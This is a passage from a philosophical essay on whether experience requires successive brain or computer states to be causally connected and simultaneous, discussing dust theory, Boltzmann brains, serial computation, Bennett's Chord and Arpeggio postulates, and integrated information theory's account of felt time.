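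The copy would meet the requirement if we also counted what it would do over a longer time or after restarting from a different state, because it would follow the same rules as the woman's brain. But the requirement would then be the same as Chalmers's demand for lawful transitions, and no one could establish from a recording of the copy's single second that the copy meets that demand.

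## Scattered, paused and reordered states: must successive moments be connected?

A chance copy of the woman's brain has no past, but during its one second each of its states brings about the next. We can also imagine states like hers that occur years apart, in different places or in the wrong order. Whether they would amount to her experience depends on whether successive moments must be continuous, which can mean four things:

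- **Order.** The states occur in the right order in time.
- **No gaps.** Each state follows the one before it without a wait.
- **Dependence.** Each state depends causally on the one before it, so a change to the earlier state would have changed the later one.
- **Same carrier.** The same physical thing goes through all the states.

A waking brain has all four. Other cases have only some of them, or none:

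| Case | Order | No gaps | Dependence | Same carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer stops for a year, then continues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A computer stops, and a different one continues from its saved data | yes | no | yes | no |
| A computer works out the steps from last to first | no | yes | yes, but in reverse | yes |
| A screen replays a recording of a brain | yes | yes | no | yes |
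| Random events across the universe happen to match the steps | no | no | no | no |

### Pauses and changes of machine

Suppose a computer simulates the woman's brain in one-millisecond steps. She looks at the red ball for one second, and someone stops the computer for a year after step 500 of that second. The memory holds the state from step 500 until the computer restarts and computes step 501. Unless the program checks the date, the length of the pause doesn't affect any later step, so the simulated woman will say that she saw the ball without interruption. The later steps still depend on step 500, because if someone changed the stored data during the year, those steps would change too.

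If the machine stopped for a year after every step, one second of the simulated woman's life would take a thousand years to simulate. Someone who thinks gaps destroy an experience has to say how long a gap must be to do so. Ordinary processors wait between the ticks of their clocks, and no length between a billionth of a second and a year seems like a natural threshold. One could rule out gaps of any length, which would mean that digital computers can't have experiences, but it is hard to see why a wait should matter if it changes none of the states that follow. It seems more reasonable to say that the woman experiences nothing during each year-long pause and can't notice the interruption.

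The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) says in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* that if someone translates a simulation's program and data for a completely different computer, the mental life of its inhabitants carries on as before. Here too, later states depend on earlier ones, since an error in the saved data would affect what the new machine does.

We can ask whether anyone is seeing a red ball without settling whether the woman herself survives such a move. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that destroys a person's cells and sends a blueprint to a space station, which builds an exact copy. McQueen and Müller (2026) explain in *Realism about the external world* that, on the theory of the self Parfit favoured, there need not be a fact about whether the person has survived.

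Chatbots already run with pauses. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a language model produces each word fragment by a separate computation, and that a wait of any length between fragments doesn't affect its output. He resists the inference that any experience it had would be confined to a single instant, because each computation also takes account of the conversation so far. He compares the model's putative consciousness to a necklace of beads in random colours, because successive words don't resemble each other as successive moments of an animal's experience do. He offers this as a poetic image, not a claim about what the model feels.

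### Running the steps backwards

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself out of order. The computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then works out the intervening states backwards, but the copy experiences time running forwards. *Dust*, a reader's critique of the novel, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, complete with memories, without calculating the states that lead up to it. Egan agrees in his own commentary, *The Dust Theory*, that such a shortcut would almost certainly be impossible for a simulated brain and body.

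It is easy for simpler systems. Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 3 at every step and keeps only the last digit. We can find step 4 directly, since 4 × 3 = 12 leaves 2, and then subtract 3 repeatedly to get the earlier steps. The two methods produce the same numbers but respond differently if we set step 3 to 8:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
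| Forwards, with step 3 set to 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Backwards | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Backwards, with step 3 set to 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

When the counter runs backwards, each step is still connected to its neighbours, but the earlier steps depend on the later ones. If an experience requires each moment to arise from the one before, the backwards run doesn't produce that experience.

For a brain, Egan suggests first running the simulation in normal order in some obscure code, then translating the final state into the usual format. But like the encrypted emulation, the coded run would have the same causal structure as an ordinary one, so the experience might already have occurred before the backwards run began. Many programs also can't be reversed. If an AND gate gives 0, for instance, we can't tell which of three pairs of inputs it received. The computer would have to look up the earlier states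 in a record of the coded run, and would then only be replaying a recording.

Egan acknowledges that the experiments prove nothing, because Durham's copy ends up in the same state whatever order the computer uses. The copy therefore could not settle the matter by reporting what it felt.

### Dust theory and what dependence excludes

Durham concludes that states form a mind if they fit the right pattern, however they are arranged in time and space. Zuboff's separated neurons still fired at the right times, but this "dust theory" doesn't require that. Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, but says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He answers the objection that a mind's states must cause one another by saying that, on this theory, causality is only correlations between states.

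We can test this answer on a small computation whose state consists of 10 bits and which runs for 100 steps. Suppose that 100 random sources in different galaxies produce 10 bits each, and that no source affects another. Each source has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰ of matching its step, so the chance that they all match is

(2⁻¹⁰)¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹.

If they did all match, we might refuse to count them as a run of the computation because the match was so improbable, or because the sources have no connection. These reasons come apart:

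| | Each state depends on the last | No state depends on the last |
|---|---|---|
| Practically certain to match | a computer runs the program | a screen replays a recording of the run |
| Matches with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | a computer runs a program after its 1,000-bit starting state arose by chance | 100 random sources produce the right bits |

The computer that started by chance works once it has started, so its improbable origin doesn't disqualify it. Improbability can't rule out the random sources everywhere either, because in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ independent attempts the chance of at least one complete match is about 63%. A large enough universe would contain many matches, so improbability is only a reason not to expect one nearby.

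The random sources fail because their outputs don't depend on one another. If we changed the bits for step 40, the source for step 41 would still produce the same bits. Knowing step 40 also doesn't help predict step 41, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking any particular value either way.

This also weakens Egan's answer, since the sources aren't correlated. The 100 matching states follow the program's rule 99 times in a row only because supporters of dust theory pick out states that do, from a universe containing countless other random states that don't. So even if causality is nothing but correlation, dust need not have any causal structure.

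Egan himself thinks there is empirical evidence against the theory. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, those with chaotic surroundings would outnumber those with uniform laws of nature by billions to one. We would then expect to see chaos around us, but we don't. The forum post *getting over dust theory* questions this dismissal, but Egan's evidence still seems to count. Even if only observers in an orderly universe could discuss the theory, that would explain why we find enough order to think and talk, but not why distant stars obey the same laws as our brains.

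A commenter on the post argues that we can ignore dust minds for practical purposes because nobody could interact with them. This does not show that they feel nothing, since nobody could interact with a simulated person in a sealed computer either.

### Clocks, playbooks and tapes

Moravec defends a view much like dust theory. He starts from the claim that a simulated person's experience doesn't depend on how a computer encodes the simulation. Something encodes a simulation, he says, if it can be translated into a recognisable form. Some translations are easy and others hopelessly impractical, but he sees no obvious cutoff, so he proposes to accept all of them. A large enough table can translate anything into any series of events, so on this view a clock simulates a whole world, given a "playbook" that lists what happens at each tick. The clock isn't even needed, since we could read the playbook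 at any pace.

Moravec concludes from this that possible worlds and their inhabitants exist as mathematical objects, and that computers, books and brains are only ways of looking at them. Most people would instead reject some of the translations. *Existence as Ascription* takes a view similar to Moravec's, that an interpretation connects a simulated mind's experience to its machine. Moravec accepts that the atoms of a rock can be read as a mind. He also accepts that someone who simulates a person in pain isn't necessarily more wicked than someone who writes a sad novel, because the suffering exists among the mathematical objects anyway.

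The weak step is inferring from the lack of a cutoff that we should accept every translation. How hard a process is to read has little to do with whether its states depend on one another. Changing one state of an encrypted emulation changes the next, even though the emulation is practically unreadable. If we rewrite page 40 of a playbook, which is easy to read, page 41 stays the same. Moravec replies that books can be interactive too. Some old textbooks sent readers to different pages depending on their answers, and he says we can regard any robot or person as a compact version of such a script. But this only makes the next page depend on the reader's choice, and the pages still don't produce one another.

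One of Moravec's own examples also counts against his view. He notes that finding a particular book in a library of all possible books takes as much effort as writing it, so the library contributes no information. Similarly, picking out the matching states in dust takes about as much information as writing them down, as with the labels on the random rock. Moravec thinks the characters in the library's books can still appreciate their own existence, but he gives no independent reason to believe it.

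*The conscious tape*, a forum essay, arrives at the idea of a static mind through a different argument. If consciousness is the output of a computation, it shouldn't matter how or when a machine produces it. We could write the whole output on a tape, and the tape, or the information on it, would be conscious even though nothing was happening. If consciousness is instead the process of computing, the essay argues, we are no longer computationalists, because computational analysis doesn't include any extra by-product that one method of getting an answer has and another lacks. The essay doesn't resolve this dilemma.

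A computationalist can say that consciousness depends on the process rather than the record. Chalmers's definition of a computational description includes the rules for moving between states, whereas the essay assumes that such a description covers only outputs and stored representations. A tape doesn't implement those rules, because changing one entry has no effect on the others. One commenter doubted that a full record was the same as the program but still thought that a machine replaying the record would reproduce the consciousness. Replaying it would restore the order of the states in time, but later states still wouldn't depend on earlier ones.

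Another commenter wondered whether we would have to switch on a dormant machine that contained a mind. If the machine has no inputs, its starting state and the number of steps determine its later state, so perhaps we need only start a counter. Someone asked in reply whether starting a stopwatch would make a comatose patient well. Each reading of a stopwatch depends on the one before, so dependence between whole states is not enough. The stopwatch, like Chalmers's clock, lacks interaction between parts.

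### A law for the next moment

Someone who denies that successive moments must be physically connected still has to explain why experience is orderly. Moravec suggests that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universe that can contain us, and that our consciousness continues most simply if that universe's laws stay the same. *Realism about the external world* presents a debate between its two authors about an exact version of this idea, called Algorithmic Idealism. One of them defends the view that a person is an "unembedded pattern", which doesn't belong to any particular brain or place.

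In the simplest model, a person's present state is a string of bits x, and the next state adds a bit b. The chance of b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is, roughly, the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits produces the string. Short programs are likelier to turn up by chance, so P favours strings that a short program can generate. After a long run of 1s, for example, another 1 is very likely. The defender argues that people will therefore probably find themselves in what looks like a world with simple laws.

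The critic asks what these are probabilities of. In the physical world, continuity in space and time lets us group a series of states into one self, but abstract strings have no position in either. The string for someone reading this sentence could be followed by one in which they read the next sentence, one in which they start again or one in which they throw the text away. The defender answers that "what will happen to me next?" is a basic question that the theory doesn't need to define in other terms. Having to treat the question as basic is a serious drawback of doing without physical connections, and the theory still needs a law that links each moment to the next.

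### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance from matter or radiation near thermal equilibrium, with memories of a life that never happened. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that they form at a rate of roughly 1 in e^(10⁶⁶), which is so small that the choice of units hardly matters. A universe as old as ours would contain practically none, but one that lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds and kept fluctuating would contain far more of them than ordinary observers. Carroll thinks our universe may instead settle into a quantum state in which no such fluctuations occur.

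If a Boltzmann brain works for one second, its states during that second come in order and without gaps, each depends on the last, and they all occur in the same brain. By any of the four standards, it could have a one-second experience of a red ball. Its states have no such connection to the breakfast it seems to remember, because that breakfast never happened. If the brain falls apart at once, it has no successive states, so it has an experience only if a single instant is enough for one. A series of such instantaneous brains, each matching a different moment of the woman's second, would be a case of dust.

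If an experience must have a real history, then no Boltzmann brain is conscious, and anyone with a toothache could infer that they are not a Boltzmann brain and that their brain has a past of the right kind. It seems unlikely that we could learn so much about cosmology just from being in pain.

Carroll doesn't deny that Boltzmann brains have experiences. His argument concerns what we may reasonably believe:

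1. Suppose our best theory implies that nearly all observers with exactly our memories and surroundings are random fluctuations.
2. Then we are probably random fluctuations too.
3. If so, our memories of experiments and physics lessons have no reliable connection to anything that happened.
4. But those memories are our grounds for accepting the theory.

The theory could be true, but we couldn't be justified in believing it. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable and recommends giving them a prior probability near zero. Checking our surroundings again wouldn't help, because nearly all observers who remember a successful check would be fluctuations too.

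Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, finds it disturbing to need a separate principle here. He thinks comparing how probable each theory makes our observations should in principle be enough. Algorithmic Idealism makes the number of Boltzmann brains irrelevant. An ordinary brain's next observations are simple to describe given what it already contains, because its surroundings are closely related to its state. A Boltzmann brain's surroundings are random, so the theory gives a low probability to its next observations, which have no such simple description. The critic replies that the Boltzmann brain's state might already include traces of the surrounding chaos, which would make its disintegration easy to predict.

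### Sleep, the direction of time and broken links

Deep sleep and anaesthesia interrupt consciousness for hours, and people wake up with their memories intact. This shows that a life can contain gaps in experience, but not that a single experience can. Sleep also differs from stopping a computer because, as Shanahan points out, a sleeping brain remains full of electrical activity. The morning is connected to the evening because it depends on it, since the woman wakes up remembering the red ball only if the evening left traces in her brain.

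Physics raises a harder problem for dependence. The basic laws of mechanics let us calculate later states from earlier ones or earlier from later, so they give no obvious reason to say that the later state depends on the earlier. Carroll notes that a Boltzmann brain would most likely assemble slowly, through the reverse of its later decay. If the brain is conscious once formed, he finds it natural to think that it was also conscious while it was assembling, with felt time running backwards, though he adds that the link between felt time and entropy is controversial.

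One reply is that dependence gets its direction from the universe's very orderly beginning, which is also why we have records of the past and not of the future. A defender could also drop the direction and require only that, of any two neighbouring states, one depends on the other. The backwards counter and the assembling brain would then meet the requirement, but the 100 random sources would still fail. This version seems safer because it doesn't make experience depend on a direction that the basic laws of physics may not contain.

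It is also hard to say how much dependence is enough. Suppose a power surge wipes the 10-bit computer's memory after step 50 and, by a 1 in 1,024 chance, writes exactly the bits that belong to step 51. The computer then continues normally. If one such accident destroys the experience, it does so without changing any of the computer's states. If it doesn't, we can add more accidents until all 99 links between steps are broken and only randomly produced states remain.

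A defender could say that an experience needs some minimum number of connected steps. If it needs 20, one accident in the middle of a 100-step run leaves two chains of 50, both long enough. An accident after every tenth step leaves only chains of ten, which are too short. But nobody knows what the minimum is, and an accident might replace only three of the ten bits. Parfit could accept that there is no exact point at which a person stops surviving, but it is harder to accept that there might be no fact about whether anyone has a toothache.

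## Must the parts of one experience exist at the same time?

A woman looking at a red ball sees it as red and round at once. Suppose the neurons that respond to its colour start firing a few hundredths of a second before those that respond to its shape, and stop before the others start. Each state of her brain depends on the one before, but no single state includes the basis of both the colour and the shape. Whether she could still have one experience of a red, round ball depends on whether experience requires co-instantiation, meaning that all its ingredients exist at the same time.

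### Three models of experience in time

The problem is harder if the ball is rolling. The woman seems to see it move, and not merely to work out that it has moved. But movement takes time, and if she is aware only of the present instant, it is unclear how she could see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes three main models of how such experiences are possible, or why they only seem to be. Each model asks something different of the brain:

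| Model | What an experience is | What the brain must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematic | A still, like one frame of a film | Produce one still after another |
| Retentional | Momentary, but with content that covers a short stretch of time | Hold information about the recent past in its present state |
| Extensional | Itself extended in time, like the change it presents | Go through a process whose successive phases together form the basis of the experience |

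The cinematic model requires the least of the brain, but its defenders have to explain why we seem to see movement. Having one experience after another is not enough to experience the change between them. If one person hears only the note C and another person then hears only D, neither hears the change from C to D.

Retentional theorists conclude that anyone who is aware of a succession must be aware of it at one moment. The philosopher Izchak Miller called this the Principle of Simultaneous Awareness. Extensional theorists reject it, because they think awareness unfolds along with the events. When a traffic light changes, we see the red light before we see the green one. On their view, an experience of change has earlier and later parts, so they can't all exist at the same time.

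Neuroscience has done little to settle this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent and Wittmann (2021) argue that most leading neural theories cover only processes shorter than 300 milliseconds. Those processes may explain why things seem simultaneous, but experiences of change plausibly depend on processes lasting from 300 milliseconds to three seconds or more.

### Experience as a path

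Many theories describe a state of mind as a list of how active each neuron is at one instant. Fekete and Edelman (2011) argue in *Towards a computational theory of experience* that no such list could be an experience. Suppose three neurons respond to red, green and blue respectively, so that seeing red is the pattern 1, 0, 0. One neuron firing is much like another, so the pattern for red differs from the pattern for green partly because different neurons are silent. The content of the experience would then depend on units that are doing nothing. Fekete and Edelman also object that the space of all possible lists has no structure of its own, so it could not explain why orange looks more like red than like blue.

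Fekete and Edelman propose that an experience is a trajectory, a path through a series of activity states. The paths in *System, Subsystem, Hive* (Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman, 2016) have a definite length, such as 100 milliseconds or one second. In *I am what I am*, Edelman and Fekete (2013) add that a system that computes its future from its past and its inputs acts as its own interpreter. This takes time, so they regard experience as a process and not a state.

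How rich an experience can be depends on the space of all the paths open to the system. According to *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, what matters is how complex the shape of this space is. We can illustrate the idea with a unit that is either on (1) or off (0) and paths of three steps. Let two paths be neighbours if they differ at only one step:

| How the unit behaves | Possible paths | Shape of the space |
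|---|---|---|
| It switches at random | All eight | A cube |
| It never stays in one state for three steps | 001, 011, 010, 110, 100, 101 | A ring around a hole |
| It keeps the state it starts in | 000, 111 | Two separate points |

At any instant, all three units have the same two possible states, so they differ only in their paths. The random unit has the most paths, but they form a single block without gaps or clusters. A brain under anaesthesia might similarly be active but have little or no experience, because its possible paths form too simple a space. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman's later version of the theory has separate measures for a system's capacity, the richness of its experience and the structure of that experience.

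The theory excludes the replayed brain because a clamp that overrides every other influence leaves only one possible path, however complicated. It also allows the woman's neurons for colour and shape to fire at different points along the same path.

However, the measure of richness depends on paths the system does not take. Fekete and colleagues say that we can tell which dynamics a system implements only by considering everything it could do under normal conditions. Maudlin's question of how an unused capacity can affect a present experience therefore arises here too. If relying on silent neurons is a fault in a theory, relying on unused paths seems no better. This objection does not apply to the point that computing takes time.

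### All the ingredients, but never together

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, gives the question of co-instantiation an exact form. An ingredient is a set of states, and it holds whenever the system is in one of them. A moment of experience covers a window of successive states. We can then require either of two things:

- **Occurrence.** For every ingredient, there is a time in the window when it holds.
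- **Co-instantiation.** There is a time in the window when every ingredient holds.

All the guests at a party may visit the house during the evening without ever being there together. Bennett proves that the two requirements differ by using a system with three states, a, b and c. One ingredient, which we can call "red", is the set {a, c}. The other, "round", is {b, c}:

| State | Red holds | Round holds | Both hold |
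|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | no |
| b | no | yes | no |
| c | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the system goes from a to b during the window. Red holds at the first step and round at the second, so both occur, but they hold together only in c, which the system never enters. If all the ingredients hold at one time, each of them holds at some time, so co-instantiation is the stricter requirement. The two requirements are guaranteed to agree only if the window contains a single state or there is at most one ingredient.

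The proof doesn't settle which requirement applies to experience, so Bennett states two rival postulates. His preprint calls them StrongSync and WeakSync, and the version that Bennett published in May 2026 calls them Chord and Arpeggio:

- **Chord.** A moment is experienced only if all its ingredients hold together at some instant in the window.
- **Arpeggio.** Each ingredient must hold at some time in the window, and some moments are experienced although their ingredients never hold together.

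Neither postulate gives a sufficient condition for experience. Chord resembles the Principle of Simultaneous Awareness, but it concerns the physical basis of experience. If the experience of hearing C give way to D has one ingredient for each note, Chord requires both ingredients to be present in the brain at some instant. A retentional theorist can accept this requirement. An extensional theorist would reject it for melodies but could still accept it for the experience of seeing a ball as red and round.

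### How many parts can act at once

Bennett applies this to hardware. Suppose that an experience needs n contributors to be active together, and that a machine allows at most c of them to be active at any instant. If c is less than n, then at every instant at least n − c contributors are inactive. The machine therefore never co-instantiates the experience's ingredients, however long the window is, even though all the ingredients occur within the window if each contributor takes a turn.

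For example, a strictly serial computer might update four simulated neurons, P, Q, R and S, one after another:

| Tick | Neuron that the computer is updating | Neurons with new values in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P |
| 2 | Q | P, Q |
| 3 | R | P, Q, R |
| 4 | S | P, Q, R, S |

If Chord is true, this computer can't have any experience that needs two or more neurons to be active at once, but if Arpeggio is true, it still could. Bennett acknowledges that real computers aren't perfectly serial at the physical level, so we would still have to find out the physical scale at which simultaneous activity matters.

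The result also depends on counting only the neuron that the computer is updating. At tick 4, all four new values are in memory together. Bennett proves that if every ingredient, once it begins, holds until the end of the window, then they all hold together as soon as the last one begins. Computer memory is designed to keep values in this way, so even a strictly serial computer can satisfy Chord if the ingredients are stored values.

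Bennett could reply that stored values don't do anything while they wait. He says consciousness needs ingredients each of which "simultaneously acts upon the others as they act on it". That would be a reason to exclude the four memory cells, but this requirement concerns causes as well as timing. It is also unclear whether every contributor must be active, since under integrated information theory, silent neurons can contribute.

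Another of Bennett's theorems makes it even harder to say what "at one time" means. Any condition on a window of states can be rewritten as a condition on a single, larger state that includes the whole window. When the system goes from a to b, we can describe it as being in the state (a, b), in which red and round have both occurred. This may be a good description of what the system physically contains if it keeps a record of its last state, but otherwise it only renames two successive states. Someone who accepts Chord needs a rule that distinguishes these cases.

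### Simultaneity in a rock

Since any set of states can be an ingredient, even a rock can satisfy Chord. Let "red" be the set of the rock's total states at 12:01 and 12:03, and "round" the set of its total states at 12:02 and 12:03. Both ingredients hold at 12:03. We can add any number of other ingredients by including the state at 12:03 in each.

This doesn't make the rock conscious, because Chord is only a necessary condition. But it means requiring simultaneity can't exclude trivial implementations unless we also restrict the mapping or require the ingredients to affect one another.

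Simultaneity isn't enough to unite genuine ingredients into one experience either. If the woman sees a red ball while her neighbour has a toothache, the ingredients of both experiences exist at the same time, but nobody has an experience that includes both the ball and the toothache.

### Evidence for synchrony

Bennett prefers Chord because of evidence from the brain. In a 2007 experiment, Lucia Melloni and colleagues used masking, which can stop people from consciously seeing something. Local brain activity changed in similar ways whether or not people saw the stimulus, but when they saw it, fast electrical rhythms in distant areas of the cortex briefly synchronised. Bennett also cites results from the perturbational complexity index and a finding that the brain's response to a magnetic pulse can stay local in dreamless sleep. He says these results don't prove Chord but make Arpeggio much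 less compelling.

The evidence seems to support interaction more than simultaneity. Two brain areas can have synchronised rhythms even if one always peaks five milliseconds after the other, because this kind of synchrony requires only a stable relation between the rhythms. The experiments with magnetic pulses test whether activity spreads through the brain, which takes time. Someone who accepts Arpeggio but also requires the ingredients to affect one another would expect the same results.

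Bennett proposes comparing two systems that behave alike, one that updates its parts simultaneously and one that updates them in turn. For each system, researchers would measure the shortest window in which all the ingredients occur and the shortest in which they all hold at the same time. He defines the second window as a single instant or, if the ingredients never coincide, as infinite. The comparison could therefore show whether a system satisfies Chord, but not whether Chord is true, because the two systems would give the same reports, as in the unfolding argument.

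### Signal delays and the choice of time grain

Signals in the brain also take time to arrive. If a signal travels at 5 metres per second, it would need 20 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of cortex. Two areas that far apart could be active in the same millisecond, but neither could respond to the other's activity until 20 milliseconds later.

This creates a difficulty for Chord. If Chord requires only that neurons be active together, we can apply it at a very fine time grain. An impulse lasts about a millisecond, so many neurons are active together even within a billionth of a second, whereas a strictly serial processor has only one active contributor at each step. But neurons active at the same instant need not be affecting one another, so their simultaneous activity doesn't explain why their contents belong to one experience.

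If Chord instead requires mutual influence, we need to use longer time steps. A signal can cross the 10 centimetres and return in 50 milliseconds, so we could count the two areas as acting on each other within one step of that length. But a 3-gigahertz processor completes 150 million cycles in that time. It could update many simulated neurons and pass their effects back and forth, so by this standard the simulated neurons might also be acting on one another simultaneously.

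Simultaneity is even less clear for Zuboff's scattered neurons. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous, so Chord might give no observer-independent answer about those neurons. Within a head, such differences are negligible at ordinary speeds.

Edelman and Fekete think we shouldn't ask which part of a system "knows what when". They compare experience with temperature, which belongs to many atoms jointly, not to any one of them. On their view, we shouldn't expect to assign experience to an exact place and time. The comparison is helpful, but physicists have good reasons for choosing the region and period over which they measure a temperature. *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012) accepts that a theory of machine consciousness needs a principled choice of levels in space and time.

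### Integrated information theory and felt time

Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the time grain, and Tononi and Koch (2015) thought it gave about 100 milliseconds for human experience. They concluded that the "seemingly continuous" stream of consciousness is a series of snapshots that don't overlap.

*In search of lost time* (Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, 2022) objects that this conflicts with the theory's claim that experience is identical to causal structure. If experience is continuous and the causal structure is a series of separate snapshots, the two aren't identical. The paper also argues that calling the continuity an illusion doesn't help, because the illusion is itself part of experience and the theory must account for it.

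Singhal and colleagues also doubt that a single time grain is enough. When we listen to someone speak, the processes that locate the sound take one or two milliseconds, but we hear the tone of voice over a couple of seconds. If a melody repeats the same five notes in three bars, the third bar can sound different from the first because of what came before. We can also hear three beats as a series even when bursts of noise separate them. They think isolated snapshots can't explain how we connect these sounds.

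Singhal and colleagues therefore propose a further axiom, that every experience is extended in time, continuous and directed. Tononi had rejected a similar axiom because some experiences, such as certain meditative states, seem timeless. They reply that people also describe these states as having no content or parts, which would count against the existing axioms too. This is a fair objection to how the theory chooses its axioms, but it doesn't show that every experience has a felt duration.

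Grasso and colleagues set out an account of felt time in 2026 that doesn't add an axiom. On their account, an experience is still a single snapshot, but it can contain a feeling of succession. Its physical basis is a row of units whose connections have a direction, from a "now" end to a "then" end. We can compare it with the row that accounts for felt space, in which neighbours affect each other both ways:

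| Row | Units that the cause of group CDE concerns | Units that its effect concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Felt space | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| Felt time | D, E | C, D |

In the row for felt time, each distinction has its cause towards "now" and its effect towards "then". Grasso and colleagues identify each distinction with a felt moment that points from the present towards what has just passed. Longer moments include shorter ones. If the effect of one moment overlaps the cause of another, we feel them as earlier and later. When the woman sees the ball roll, the whole movement she sees at once corresponds to a single state of the row.

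A row whose connections run only one way has no integrated information, so it can contribute to an experience only as part of a larger complex in which other connections lead back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies integrated information theory as cinematic, based on Tononi and Koch (2015). The 2026 account looks more like a retentional model, because a single state presents a stretch of time. It answers part of the objection by Singhal and colleagues, since a snapshot can now have felt duration and direction, and shorter moments can lie within longer ones. It is less clear why one snapshot seems to continue into the next. A defender could say that their contents overlap, because the end of a movement in one snapshot can reappear as the recent past in the next. But the two snapshots would still be separate experiences with similar contents, and nothing in the causal structure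 of either would join them.

Grasso and colleagues derive several predictions from their account. The felt present should last longer if the row contains more units. Activity nearer the "then" end should make a stimulus seem less recent. Changes in the connections should make time seem to pass faster or slower even if neural activity stays the same.

Their account also implies that the ball need not have rolled. If a chance copy of the woman's brain existed only long enough to be in one such state, it could still experience seeing the ball roll. On the extensional model, the copy would have to last as long as the movement it seemed to see. Fekete and Edelman also require the copy to last long enough to follow a path, because they hold that a single state is not an experience.
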